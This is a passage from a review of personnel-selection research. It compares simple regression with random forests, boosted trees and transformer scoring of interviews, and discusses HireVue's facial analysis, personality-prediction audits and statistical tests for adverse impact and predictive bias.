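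On average, the forest explained 85% as much variance as the elastic net, so its correlations were about 8% lower. Ordinary regression explained 81% as much as the elastic net when it used 27 narrow trait scores, but only 42% as much when it used the five broad traits. When Elleman and colleagues applied the elastic net to the 27 trait scores, it did no better than ordinary regression. So predictive accuracy depended heavily on how finely they scored personality, and the forest gained nothing from its ability to find interactions.

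However, Elleman and colleagues tuned the elastic net carefully but left the forest's main setting at the software's default and grew only 100 trees, to keep the computing time under a week. They acknowledge that a tuned forest might have done better. The winning model was also not especially readable, since its formula for body mass index, for instance, had 78 questions.

Fokkema and colleagues got a similar result when they replaced their six interest scores with the 48 questions behind them. Explained variance rose by about half, which makes the correlation about a fifth higher. Boosted trees predicted best on the test group, but no flexible method significantly or substantially outperformed logistic regression with a penalty on its weights. Fokkema and colleagues add that with 300 or 500 people, scale scores may well predict better than single questions.

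Biographical questionnaires, or biodata, are a more promising place to look for interactions. They ask about past experience and behaviour, such as how many jobs a person has held, and the questions often have little to do with one another. Putka, Beatty and Reeder (2018), in *Modern Prediction Methods*, used biodata to introduce organisational researchers to random forests, boosting and penalised regression, which the field's main journals had barely covered. In their example, models built on individual questions were consistently better on average than models built on scales.

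The clearest gain for a forest also comes from biodata. Affourtit, Allen and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Empirically Keyed and Random Forest Scoring Models in Biodata Assessments*, compared a forest with an empirical key, the traditional way to score these questionnaires. A key gives each answer points based on the outcomes of people who chose it, then adds up the points. If employees who had held four or more jobs in five years were rated 0.2 standard deviations below average, that answer might score −0.2. Because each answer has its own points, a key can capture a curved relationship within one question, but it misses interactions between questions.

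In the first organisation, with 1,410 people, predictive validity was .382 for the key and .412 for the forest. If scores and outcomes follow a bell curve, 62.5% of people in the top half of the key's scores would also be in the top half on the criterion, compared with 63.5% for the forest. The increase was smaller in a second organisation, whose 524 people Affourtit and colleagues had kept out of the training data.

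Affourtit and colleagues compared the forest only with the key, so the source of its .030 gain is unclear. A key usually scores each question separately, so two questions about nearly the same thing both count in full. Penalised regression allows for such overlap and might have matched the forest. The gain over the best simple model could therefore be smaller than .030.

### Personnel records

The largest difference between simple and complex models appears in personnel records. Heidemann, Hülter and Tekieli (2024), in *Machine learning with real-world HR data*, tried to predict which of about 20,000 employees of a German federal agency would resign within six months. Most of their 27 predictors came from the agency's files, such as age, salary, commuting distance and sick days, while others described the wider economy and the pandemic. They fitted eight methods to data from earlier months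 and tested them on July to December 2020.

The random forest had an AUC of .87, against .77 for logistic regression, .76 for the elastic net and .68 for a single tree. The forest flagged 3,398 of the 115,000 monthly records in the test period, 598 of them correctly. It found 54% of the records that preceded a resignation, while logistic regression found 9%. These percentages exaggerate the difference between the models, because a model that flags more records will also catch more resignations. The AUC does not depend on how many records each model flags, and it still shows a sizeable gap.

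Raw records often don't meet Dawes's condition that a higher value always goes with a better outcome. In the agency's data, the risk of resignation rose with commuting distance up to about 15 kilometres and then slowly fell. The risk was U-shaped for length of service. It fell with age among men but rose with age among women. Nobody had recoded these variables, as developers do with the questions on a scale, so a straight line fitted them badly. An additive model with separate age curves for men and women could represent all of these patterns and stay readable. Heidemann and colleagues did not try one, so the gap of .10 probably overstates what the agency would lose by insisting on a readable model.

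The forest may also have had an unfair advantage. Each employee has one record a month, and a person who resigns has up to six records marked as leaving. Their salary, age and commute hardly change from one record to the next. Suppose the training data ran up to June 2020 and an employee left that October. The training data would already include this person's records for April, May and June, marked as leaving, and the forest could classify the July record correctly because it closely matches them. A weighted sum can do little of this kind of matching. If resignations were spread evenly over the year, about 40% of the leavers' records in the test period would belong to people already marked as leavers in the training data.

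It is unclear whether this happened. Heidemann and colleagues describe the training data as the first 24 months, but also as running from January 2018 to June 2020, which is 30 months. If the training data ended in December 2019, the six-month gap before the test period would remove the problem. They could resolve this by testing the models on employees who were not in the training data.

The result applies more to keeping staff than to hiring them, because an employer has no record of an applicant's sick days or pay rises.

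### Results by data type and sample size

The table gives the main figures from the studies that compared a simple model with a forest, boosted trees or a neural network. The figures are correlations unless marked otherwise.

| Study | People | Data | Simple model | Complex model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epistola, first analysis | 2,026 cadets | Scales | Regression .46 | Boosted trees .45, forest .41 |
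| Epistola, second analysis | The same cadets | Scales and some single questions | Regression .53 | Boosted trees .53, forest .51 |
| Leitner and Arendasy | 4,155 applicants | Examination scores and background | Logistic regression 97.3% correct | Forest 96.1%, neural network 93.3% |
| Fokkema and colleagues | 55,593 graduates | 48 questions | Penalised logistic regression | Boosted trees, not significantly better |
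| Elleman and colleagues | 78,828 volunteers | 135 questions | Elastic net .33 to .51 | Forest, 15% less variance explained |
| Affourtit and colleagues | 1,410 people | Biographical questions | Empirical key .382 | Forest .412 |
| Heidemann and colleagues | About 20,000 employees | 27 records | Logistic regression, AUC .77 | Forest, AUC .87 |

When the predictors were scale scores, the complex models did no better than regression, apart from a slight improvement in Oh and colleagues' study. When they were answers to single questions, most of the improvement came from scoring the questions separately, and a penalised weighted sum captured nearly all of it. A complex model had a large lead only on the personnel records, and part of that lead may come from the study's design.

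Sample size explains less than one might expect. The two largest questionnaire studies had more than 400 training cases per question, ample for a forest to find interactions, but the forest did not beat penalised regression. Its one clear gain on a questionnaire came in Affourtit and colleagues' sample of 1,410. They were also the only ones to compare it with an empirical key, so the weaker baseline may explain the gain just as well as the biographical content does. In small samples the simple model does better, as it did with the 208 telecommunications employees.

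### How much of a gain could be chance

Affourtit and colleagues trained their models on up to 1,000 of the 1,410 people in the first organisation, which would leave about 400 to test them on. With a test group of that size, a gain of .03 could easily be due to chance.

Suppose the held-out group has 400 people, the simple model has a validity of .38 and the complex one .41, and the two models' scores correlate .90 with each other. The standard error of a correlation, the typical amount it varies by chance from one sample to the next, is roughly (1 − r²) ÷ √n, or .043 for the simple model and .042 for the complex one. If the two validities came from separate groups of 400 people, the standard error of their difference would be .06, twice the .03 gain in validity.

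But the models are tested on the same people, and their scores agree closely. A sample that happens to flatter one model will usually flatter the other. With scores that correlate .90, the chance errors in the two validities correlate about .88, and the standard error of the difference (SE) comes from

SE² = .043² + .042² − 2 × .88 × .043 × .042 ≈ .0004

so the standard error is about .02. The gain of .03 is about 1.5 standard errors. If the two models were equally valid, a gap at least this wide, in one direction or the other, would turn up in about one sample in seven. The data are consistent with anything from a loss of .01 to a gain of .07.

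The result depends heavily on how closely the models' scores agree. If they correlated .80 instead of .90, the standard error would be .03 and the gain would be no larger than its standard error. Even with scores that correlate .90, an employer would need to test the models on about 1,500 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of .03 at the usual 5% level. Cross-validation makes this number easier to reach, but most firms still do not have performance ratings for 1,500 people in one job.

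Testing several models and reporting only the best one inflates the apparent gain in validity. Suppose an analyst fits eight equally valid models, with scores that all correlate .90, and tests them on the same 400 people. On average, the best of the eight will appear about .02 more valid than the typical one. If the analyst reports only that model, chance alone would account for two-thirds of a .03 gain. Researchers avoid this by choosing the model on the training data, as Fokkema and colleagues did when they tuned their methods by cross-validation, and by reporting every method they tried.

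### Baselines, criteria and authors

A comparison can be unfair to either simple or complex models. Affourtit and colleagues, like Heidemann and colleagues, compared forests with simple models that other simple models might well have beaten. Elleman and colleagues, by contrast, did not tune their forest. Leitner and Arendasy did little tuning of any model and gave their network only 32 hidden units, so their result is weak evidence against neural networks in general. A fair comparison for an employer would put equal effort into both sides, and would include an elastic net and an additive model among the simple models and a tuned forest and boosted trees among the complex ones.

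The criterion is a more serious limitation. Speer and colleagues, Oh and colleagues, and Allen and colleagues all studied real job performance, but Speer and colleagues fitted only weighted sums. The cadets and the website volunteers answered questions about themselves for both the predictors and the criterion. People who like to present themselves well will do so both times, which raises the validity of every model. It is hard to say whether this helps simple or complex models more. A supervisor's rating might also depend on the same traits in a different way.

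Most of these comparisons also took the training and test data from the same source, so they offer little evidence to an employer buying a model built elsewhere. Affourtit and colleagues tested their models in a second organisation, where the forest's advantage shrank. That could be chance, or the forest may have learned interactions peculiar to the first organisation. A model with a few broad weights is less likely to depend on such details, but a firm should check both models on its own staff before relying on either.

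People who compare scoring methods often have a stake in one of them. Elleman and colleagues introduced a method that picks the most predictive questions and weights them equally. They reported that it came fifth of six on complete data, which is a good reason to trust their other figures. Fokkema wrote the software for rule ensembles, one of the two methods that Fokkema and colleagues say may improve on regression most consistently. They published their code and results, so anyone can check this claim.

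Companies that sell assessments have a stronger interest in reporting a gain, because a new scoring method gives customers a reason to pay more. They also hold many of the large applicant datasets that such comparisons need. A vendor can run ten comparisons and publish only the one with the largest gain, and readers would see a properly cross-validated result without knowing about the other nine. Before relying on a vendor's figure, an employer should ask how many comparisons the vendor ran, which simple models it tried, and whether it will supply both models' scores for the employer's own staff.

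## Scoring text, speech and video

Tests and questionnaires give the call-centre firm numbers that can go straight into a weighted sum. If the firm also asks applicants to describe a time they dealt with an angry customer, it has to turn each answer into a number first. The firm then has to choose between a readable and an opaque method for that earlier step.

The firm could score the answers with a neural network or by the words they contain, or pay people to mark them against a guide. It could also replace the open question with a structured test, for instance one that describes the angry customer and asks the applicant to pick one of four replies. Human marking is slow. In Study 3 of *Improving measurement and prediction in personnel selection* (Koenig, Tonidandel and colleagues, 2023), raters spent about 250 hours marking the answers of 500 applicants. They would have needed three and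 a half months, working around the clock, to mark the answers the organisation collected in a single month. For an employer of that size, the realistic alternative to computer scoring is often a structured test.

### From an answer to a score

If the applicant speaks, software first transcribes the recording. In Study 4, Koenig and colleagues found that the software's errors equaled 11% of the words spoken in American-accented English, 18% in Indian-accented English and 21% in Chinese-accented English. Anyone can check the transcript against the recording.

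The simplest way to score the transcript is to count its words. The firm takes several hundred answers that people have already marked and fits a penalised regression to the counts. Suppose the formula starts at 2.5 and adds 0.4 for "listened", 0.3 for "apologised" and 0.2 for "refund". An applicant who writes "I listened, apologised and offered a refund" scores 3.4, and can see why. But an applicant who writes "I never listened or apologised, and I refused a refund" gets the same score. Developers can fix some of these failures, for example by counting "never" and "cannot" as one negative marker, as the researchers in Study 2 did. Word counts still miss context. *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments* (Liff, Mondragon and colleagues) gives the example of "hard", which can mean firm or difficult but is counted the same way in both cases.

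A model can be hard to follow even when its inputs are readable. In Study 2, the researchers fed the word counts into boosted trees. They could list the 25 most influential words and phrases for each exercise, but nobody could follow the calculation by hand.

A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, takes context into account. It splits the answer into words and word fragments and represents each one as a list of numbers, called an embedding. A series of layers then adjusts each word's numbers according to the other words in the answer, so "hard" ends up with different numbers beside "surface" than beside "problem". RoBERTa, the model in Study 1, has 12 such layers and about 124 million adjustable values. Its developers first trained it on a large body of text from the internet and books. The Study 1 researchers then adjusted it on marked interview answers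 until its output came close to the raters' marks.

*HireVue's Assessment Science* (Leutner, Liff and colleagues, 2021) describes how the video-interview company uses RoBERTa to produce features of each answer and then tries models such as linear and ridge regression on them. RoBERTa represents an answer as an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. A person can print the list, but no single number stands for listening or apologising. Even if the final model is a weighted sum, it is still opaque, because nobody can say what most of its terms mean.

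Researchers disagree about how well people can understand what drives a model's scores. Study 2 concedes that there is no easy way to see what makes a transformer's score high or low, and suggests showing managers some answers that scored very high and some very low. Study 3 argues that the words and phrases behind a score can be identified, which makes the model easier to explain to executives and litigants. The two studies used closely related models, so their disagreement is mainly about what counts as an explanation.

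An employer that gives a large language model a marking guide needs no marked answers to start with. Billions of weights determine how the model applies the guide, so this method may be no more readable than the others, even though the guide is in plain English. The model can also generate reasons for its mark, but these may not describe how it arrived at the mark. The employer can test a reason by changing the answer. If the stated reason for a low mark is that the applicant never apologised, adding an apology should raise the mark.

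### Agreement with human raters

Most early evidence concerns whether a computer gives the same marks as people. *Can Legal and Professional Personnel Selection Principles be Met With Machine Learning* (Campion, 2025) reviews this research, starting with a 2016 study in which a computer scored applicants' essays about their past accomplishments. The computer's scores correlated about .60 with trained raters' marks, roughly as well as the raters' marks correlated with one another. Koenig and colleagues add that the organisation expected to save $210,000 a year. They use .60 as the minimum agreement for a scoring model in practice.

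A model can agree with raters better than they agree with each other and still miss some of what they are marking. In Study 2, two raters' marks for the same exercise correlated .51. If each mark is the true quality of the answer plus random error, a model that measured true quality perfectly would correlate √.51 = .71 with a single rater, because its own scores would contain no error.

Study 2 used an online assessment centre, a set of exercises that simulate a manager's job. Participants wrote emails, for example to coach an employee who kept arriving late. The researchers trained three scoring methods on 2,522 people and tested them on 630 others. For single exercises, the transformer's scores correlated .62 on average with the assessors' scores, compared with .56 for word counts and .52 for a version that counted words only in sentences relevant to the skill.

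The length of an answer correlated .50 with the assessors' marks, so a word count would have predicted those marks almost as well as the weakest method. The transformer's scores correlated .74 with length. These averages imply that the transformer's scores and the assessors' marks would still correlate about .43 among answers of equal length, so the scores reflect more than length. The researchers argue that longer answers cover more of what the exercise asks for. That is plausible, but applicants who learn that longer answers score higher can pad theirs without becoming better managers.

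Agreement can also drop sharply when the employer changes the question, as employers regularly do to prevent cheating. Study 1 tested this with 7,017 answers to seven questions about customer service. When models were trained and tested on the same question, their scores correlated .75 on average with the raters' scores. When they were trained only on other questions from the same kind of assessment, the average was .47, and for one interview question the correlation was .04. Including 200 to 267 marked answers to the new question among 800 training answers raised the average to .65. An employer using such a model therefore still needs human raters whenever it writes a new question.

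The ratings used to train a model also affect how well it works. Hickman, Bosch and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments*, collected 1,073 mock interviews from students and online workers. Software extracted what people said, how they sounded and how they moved, including the activity of 19 facial muscle groups. One set of models learned to predict interviewers' ratings of each person's personality, and another learned to predict people's ratings of themselves. The models trained on interviewers' ratings agreed fairly consistently with interviewers and predicted academic outcomes. Those trained on self-ratings showed little evidence of reliability or validity. A likely reason is that interviewers rated only what was in the recording, which the models also had, while people's views of themselves rest on much else. Predicting academic outcomes is evidence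 beyond agreement with interviewers, but the results don't show whether the models predict job performance.

### Prediction of job performance

If the raters are poor judges of who will do the job well, a model that copies their judgments will predict poorly too. Study 2 included supervisors' ratings of 156 managers at four companies. The table compares how well each method's scores correlated with those ratings.

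| Who or what scored the emails | Coaching | Influencing |
|---|---|---|
| Human assessors | .16 | .19 |
| Word counts | .25 | .22 |
| Word counts, relevant sentences only | .26 | .22 |
| Transformer | .27 | .24 |

The transformer's validity gain over the better word-count method was .01 for coaching and .02 for influencing. With 156 people, each correlation has a standard error of nearly .08, so the sample is too small to distinguish the three computer methods. The researchers accept that an organisation might give up such a small gain for a model that is easier to interpret.

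All three computer methods had higher validity than the human assessors, though they had learned from human marks. The most likely explanation is that the models removed noise. One assessor may be strict, tired or distracted, but a model trained on thousands of marks learns mainly what the assessors have in common. If the assessors' errors are unrelated to job performance, the model's validity should equal the assessors' validity times the model's agreement with them, divided by the assessors' agreement with one another. For influencing, that gives .19 × .62 ÷ .51 = .23, close to the observed .24. For coaching, it gives .19, compared with an observed .27, but chance could easily explain that difference.

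If this explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when several people mark each answer and their marks are averaged, as it did in Study 4. Employees of a large technology company recorded spoken answers to five workplace scenarios, and at least five psychologists marked each person in the final sample. The transformer's overall scores correlated .76 with the psychologists' average marks in a held-out group. Among 290 employees with supervisors' ratings, overall scores correlated with job performance at .12 for the transformer and .13 for the psychologists. The model predicted performance about as well as a panel of five or six experts, at far lower cost.

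The researchers put the reliability of the averaged marks at .91 to .94, which fits an average over all 40 psychologists in the pool. Pairs of psychologists agreed only weakly (.21 to .29), so the reliability of an average over six would be about .6 to .7. The averages were therefore noisier than reported, which makes the model's agreement of .76 more impressive and helps explain the low validity of both scores. The company had also hired these employees through structured interviews and validated tests, which narrows the range of scores. After correcting for this and for noisy supervisor ratings, the researchers estimate a validity of .23 for the model and .25 for the psychologists.

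Study 3 had the weakest result. More than 11,000 applicants for management jobs wrote answers to open questions, and a transformer scored them. For the two skills the organisation chose to use, the model's scores correlated .77 with the raters' marks. But the combined score correlated only .07 with later supervisor ratings of 260 managers, and none of the study's correlations with performance was statistically significant. The organisation had chosen those two skills partly because they correlated best with performance, so if it used the same 260 ratings to choose them, even .07 is too high. The sample is small enough that the true validity could be .15 or more, but the study provides no evidence that it is.

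The structured tests in the same assessment did better than the open questions. The open questions added little to a problem-solving test and a situational judgment test, in which applicants respond to descriptions of work situations. The organisation based about 10% of the total score on the open answers, and the researchers recommend using them only alongside a well-validated assessment.

Liff and colleagues studied real applicants' video interviews for many jobs. They built models that score 15 competencies, such as dependability and problem solving, from the transcripts alone. The scores correlated .66 on average with trained raters' scores, and .72 when people took the interview again. In five organisations, the average correlation with job outcomes was .24 before any correction. This is the best evidence for automatic interview scoring, but four of the five authors worked for the vendor,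 HireVue. The .24 is lower than the average observed validity of .32 that Sackett and colleagues found for structured interviews, though the two figures come from different jobs and employers. HireVue's own white paper had earlier given a range of .25 to .49 for various job-related outcomes, so the later average falls just below it. Differences in statistical correction or a favourable choice of studies for the white paper could explain this.

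| Study | What the computer scored | Agreement with human raters | Correlation with job performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 essay study | Written accomplishments | About .60 | Agreement only |
| Koenig and colleagues, Study 2 | Managers' emails | .69 | .27 and .24 |
| Koenig and colleagues, Study 3 | Written answers | .77 | .07 |
| Koenig and colleagues, Study 4 | Spoken answers | .76 | .12 |
| Liff and colleagues | Video interview transcripts | .66 | .24 |

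The agreement figure for Study 2 is the average for whole skills, each of which combines two or three exercises. Across the four studies with performance data, closer agreement with raters did not go with better prediction of performance. Studies 3 and 4 had the highest agreement and the lowest validity. Four studies of such different jobs can't establish a general rule, but they are reason enough for an employer not to accept agreement as a substitute for evidence of validity. Campion concludes that these tools predict performance about as well as mental ability tests, with a validity of around .20 before correction, but validity was clearly lower in Studies 3 and 4, which he counts among the successes.

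Study 5 scored a simulation without any text. Applicants for warehouse jobs packed orders and stacked shelves in augmented reality while software recorded their moves, times and errors. The researchers compared a penalised regression with a random forest and boosted trees. On held-out workers, the regression's predictions correlated .17 with productivity, compared with .14 for the forest and .13 for the boosted trees. The regression also predicted quality slightly better. No method predicted turnover better than chance. As in most comparisons using structured data, the simple model was enough.

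### Past experience and adverse impact

A scoring method is more useful if it adds information that the employer's other tools lack. Campion describes a 2024 study by Campion, Campion, Johnson and colleagues that used machine learning to score applicants' accounts of their past experience. The scores captured skills that the existing procedure had missed. They both improved the prediction of job performance and reduced adverse impact, which selection specialists had long regarded as a trade-off.

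Adding a second score to a test can raise validity while narrowing the gap between groups. Sackett and colleagues estimate that cognitive tests have a validity of .31 and a Black–white gap of .79 standard deviations. If an experience score has a validity of .20, a gap of .10 and a correlation of .20 with the test, weighting the two equally gives a validity of .33 and a gap of .57. With a cut-off that admits the top fifth of white applicants, the share of Black applicants who pass rises from about 5% with the test alone to about 8% with the combined score.

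In this example the improvement comes from the new information. A human rater's mark for experience, or a simple count of relevant tasks, would produce the same improvement if it had the same validity and the same small group difference. Complexity helps only if it extracts something from the text that simpler methods miss. Campion also reports on studies that kept the same information but adjusted the algorithm to shrink group differences. The adjustments reduced the differences slightly and lowered validity a little.

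### Language models given a marking guide

Research on large language models as scorers has so far focused more on what the scores measure than on whether they predict job performance. In the preprint *The Construct Validity of Automated Written Interview Competency Assessments*, 117 people wrote answers to interview questions designed to assess collaboration, communication, leadership and critical thinking. A language model scored the answers on an 11-point scale, and the scores for the four skills were substantially correlated. Some correlation is natural, since people who collaborate well may also communicate well, but all four scores may also reflect something general, such as fluent writing.

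Smaller models show the same pattern. Liff and colleagues report an average correlation of .58 between scores for different competencies, not far below the .66 between a competency's score and the raters' marks for it. In Study 4, the psychologists' marks for different skills overlapped heavily, and the model's overlapped even more. A report that gives an employer separate scores for leadership and teamwork may therefore contain little more than one overall impression, in which case doubling the weight on leadership would hardly change who gets the job.

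*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026) reviews 40 works on recruitment systems, including recent ones built on language models. Zhao and Wei warn that a score can agree with people's judgements and still be wrong, and that better predictions on a company's past records do not prove that the company hires better people. None of the 40 works showed that a system could safely make the final hiring decision. An employer considering a language model as a scorer should therefore ask how well its scores correlate with later job performance. The closest published evidence comes from the smaller transformers, whose correlations ranged from .07 to .27.

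Applicants can now use language models too, and Campion warns that any narrative they submit may be machine-written and that research has few answers yet. Much of the evidence predates this problem. The performance data in Study 2 date from 2010, and the system in Study 3 has been in use since 2020, two years before ChatGPT. If many applicants submit polished answers from the same few models, their scores will differ less and be less useful for telling applicants apart. A supervised structured test is harder to cheat on, which strengthens the case for replacing the open question with one.

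### Personality scores that changed with the file format

Some products infer numerical personality scores from an applicant's résumé or LinkedIn profile. Rhea, Markey and colleagues (2022), in *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction*, tested two of them, Humantic AI and Crystal. The researchers had no access to either model. They collected job applicants' profiles, submitted different versions for the same person and compared the scores.

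Both products gave substantially different scores to a person's résumé and their LinkedIn profile, although the vendors treat the two as interchangeable. Crystal also frequently gave different scores to the same résumé in PDF and plain text. A company using a cut-off score could therefore accept or reject the same applicant depending on which file format they uploaded.

Rhea and colleagues cite a standard textbook rule that a test used for decisions about individuals should have a reliability of at least .90, and preferably .95. Automatic interview scores also fall short. Besides the .72 that Liff and colleagues report, *Beyond traditional interviews* (2024) found that the scores of a video-interview algorithm were less stable over seven months than selection standards require. Some of the change between interviews may not be error, because people who repeat an interview describe different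 events, have practised or are having a worse day. But a résumé converted from PDF to text still describes the same history, so any difference between the scores of the two versions is error.

Error of this kind limits validity. If a score with a reliability of .95 had a validity of .25, random error that cut its reliability to .50 would reduce its validity to about .18. A perfectly stable score can still be useless, such as one based on the length of a person's surname. The audit therefore shows that the products fail a minimum requirement, but it does not measure how well they predict performance. It also shows that outsiders can test an opaque model for stability by varying its inputs, although they could not find out why Crystal's scores changed.

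Rhea and colleagues mention a similar test of phone-interview software by their coauthor, the journalist Hilke Schellmann. The software scored the English competence of a candidate who had spoken only German or Chinese. They also point out that several personality predictors use DiSC, an instrument whose publisher warns against using it to screen job applicants.

### HireVue and facial analysis

HireVue's software records applicants answering set questions, and some customers also use it to score the answers. In a 2019 complaint to the Federal Trade Commission, *In re HireVue*, the nonprofit Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) alleged that the company fed data on applicants' intonation and emotions into algorithms that were secret, in some cases even to HireVue. By that account the models were opaque in both senses, because HireVue chose not to disclose them to applicants and some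 were too complex for the company itself to understand. According to EPIC, HireVue had said that facial expressions made up 10% to 30% of a score.

HireVue stopped analysing faces in new assessments in March 2020, according to Maurer (2021) in *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*, and announced the change in January 2021. Zuloaga (2021), HireVue's chief data scientist, wrote in *Industry leadership* that language had become much more predictive as natural language processing improved, and that adding nonverbal data brought no significant further gain. She told Kahn (2021), in *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit*, that nonverbal data contributed about 0.25% of a model's predictive power in most cases, and 4% for jobs with a lot of customer contact. For a model with a validity of .25, even the larger figure is a gain of at most .01. HireVue's chief executive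 told Kahn that this contribution was not worth the concerns people had about bias.

The 10% to 30% and the 0.25% can both be true, because the first measures the weight of facial data in the score and the second measures how much it adds to predictive accuracy. Zuloaga told Maurer that people's words and facial movements often match. Suppose an applicant who sounds enthusiastic usually looks enthusiastic too. A model given both signals may divide the weight between them, so that the face accounts for a fifth of the score. If the company removes the facial data and refits the model, that weight shifts to the words and the predictions hardly change. The models with and without facial data were therefore close enough in accuracy to belong to the same Rashomon set, and HireVue could choose between them on other grounds. An employer who asks a vendor only how much weight an input carries will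 learn little about whether removing it would make the predictions worse.

These figures come from the company itself, which released them while facing a complaint about the technology. But a vendor has little to gain from telling customers that a feature it used to sell was nearly worthless. Liff and colleagues, most of them HireVue staff, later gave further reasons for using only text. Earlier research had found larger group differences when models included nonverbal behaviour, and that some models using facial images worked less well for people with darker skin. Applicants may also dislike having a computer judge their expressions.

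Dropping facial data removed information that was hard to justify as job-relevant, but it did not make the model interpretable, because the language features still come from a transformer. Text-only scoring also has problems. HireVue hired an outside firm, O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing, to audit its algorithms. Kahn reports that the audit was mostly favourable but recommended investigating how the system treats different accents. Minority candidates were also more likely to give very short answers, such as "I don't know", which the system had difficulty scoring, so it sent a disproportionate number of their interviews to human reviewers.

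## Testing a selection tool for bias, with and without sight of its workings

HireVue chose its own auditors and could decide what to show them. An employer, a regulator or a rejected applicant usually has less access. The table shows which tests for bias each kind of access allows.

| What the tester has | Tests this allows | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Scores, each person's group and later job ratings | Selection-rate ratios; the test for predictive bias | Which inputs cause a difference |
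| The separate questions or features | Content review; differential item functioning | How the model combines them |
| The ability to submit applications and read the scores | Comparing altered and unaltered applications | The effect of changes nobody tried |
| The whole model | Tracing a gap in scores to particular inputs | Why the groups differ on those inputs |

### Scores and outcomes

To calculate a selection-rate ratio, a tester needs only a list of decisions and each applicant's group. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, follow EEOC guidance in also requiring the difference in rates to be statistically significant. They check this with

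z = (difference between the two rates) ÷ √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

where p is the selection rate for both groups together, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in each. A z of at least 1.96 is significant. In the earlier example, a firm selected 40 of 80 men and 21 of 60 women, so p is .436 and z is 1.77. The ratio of .70 is below four-fifths, but chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in 13. With ten times as many applicants and the same rates, z would be 5.6.

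A bias test's result also depends on which decisions the tester groups together. Bommasani and colleagues studied 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people made to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used the same vendor, pymetrics, which has applicants play short online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the job from random people in the pymetrics database. The model then either recommended each applicant or did not.

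Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of applications from white applicants and 52.5% of those from Black applicants. The ratio is .90, which raises no concern, and pymetrics's own researchers had earlier published similar results. But when Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately, 82 of the 772 positions with enough data showed adverse impact against Black applicants, while only 4 of 877 showed it against white applicants. Those 82 positions received 26% of Black applicants' applications. Another 47 positions showed adverse impact against Asian applicants and received 15% of their applications.

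Pooling hides such differences when they run in opposite directions. The researchers' summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people apply for each job. The tool recommends 70 Black and 60 white applicants for the warehouse, and 40 Black and 60 white applicants for finance. Over both jobs it recommends 55% of Black and 60% of white applicants, a ratio of .92, but the ratio in finance alone is .67.

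Running 772 tests will produce some false alarms. Bommasani and colleagues initially found adverse impact against Black applicants in 136 positions. They then applied a standard correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions to 5%, which left the 82. The true number may be higher, because about 60% of applicants had no race on record and the researchers excluded positions where fewer than 30 people had reported theirs.

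To find this, the researchers needed the position, score and self-reported race for each application, pooled across many employers, but they did not need to see inside any model. Pymetrics supplied the data under an agreement that let it remove confidential information from the paper but not block publication. An ordinary client sees only its own applicants and may not have collected their race.

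Pymetrics also tries to remove adverse impact from each model before release. A model can be free of adverse impact in the sample used to build it but still have it among later applicants, so an employer has to recalculate adverse impact for its own applicants.

An employer that has job ratings as well can run Cleary's test for predictive bias. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing subgroup differences in personnel selection through the application of machine learning*, set it out as a regression:

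rating = b₀ + b₁ × score + b₂ × group + b₃ × score × group

Group is 1 for members of the protected group and 0 for everyone else. If b₂ is not zero, people with the same score get different average ratings depending on their group. If b₃ is not zero, ratings rise more per point of score in one group than in the other. According to Zhang and colleagues, researchers find the first kind of difference more often. Usually a single line fitted to everyone predicts higher ratings for minority employees than they receive.

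The test needs a lot of data. If 200 of the call-centre firm's 800 employees belong to the protected group, the standard error of b₂ is about .08 standard deviations of the ratings, so the firm would usually miss a true difference of .10. Bommasani and colleagues could not run the test because they had no job ratings.

The regression works the same way for a weighted sum, a neural network or a secret formula because it uses only the final score. But SIOP's 2023 guidance on AI-based assessments warns that a test on the final score can reveal overall bias without showing which inputs cause it. One input may understate a group's ability while another overstates it, and if these errors cancel out, the final score will pass the test.

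### Questions and features

Once the firm has the separate questions, it can start with a content review. People who know the job and people from the groups concerned read each question and look for wording or knowledge unrelated to the work. For example, the conscientiousness questionnaire might ask applicants whether they "burn the midnight oil" to finish a job, a phrase that someone who learned English late may not know.

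The firm can check this suspicion with an analysis of differential item functioning, which compares how people from different groups with the same total score do on a single question. Among applicants with 30 points out of 40, native speakers might average 4.1 on the midnight-oil question and late learners 2.6. Since their totals are equal, the difference probably comes from the wording. The analyst repeats the comparison at every total and combines the results.

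The method relies on the total being roughly fair. If most of the questions use idioms, late learners' totals will be too low, and the analyst will be comparing them with less conscientious native speakers. The analysis can therefore find a few faulty questions in a sound questionnaire but miss a fault shared by all of them.

Both methods become impractical as the number of inputs grows. In *New Strategies for Addressing the Diversity–Validity Dilemma With Big Data*, Rottman, Gardner and colleagues consider item-by-item checks sensible for up to several hundred questions but unworkable for tens of thousands of predictors. Their own model used 16,285 predictors to score video interviews of teaching applicants. A reviewer spending one minute on each predictor would need 271 hours. SIOP's guidance raises the same concern about tools with thousands of features.

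Some features also have no content to review. Of the 16,285 predictors, 15,517 recorded whether the applicant had used a particular word, and the other 768 were the unreadable numbers of a RoBERTa embedding. In this case, the model's validity was .547 with words alone and .556 with both, so the employer could drop the embedding and lose only .009 in validity. Every remaining predictor would then at least have a name.

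### The whole model

If the call-centre firm has the formula, it can calculate how much each input contributes to a gap in final scores between groups. Suppose late learners of English score .2 standard deviations lower than native speakers on reasoning, .1 lower at interview and .8 lower on the conscientiousness questionnaire. Multiplying each difference by the input's weight gives that input's contribution to the gap in final scores.

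| Input | Weight | Group gap | Contribution | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | .5 | .2 | .10 | 34% |
| Interview | .3 | .1 | .03 | 10% |
| Conscientiousness | .2 | .8 | .16 | 55% |
| Final score | | | .29 | |

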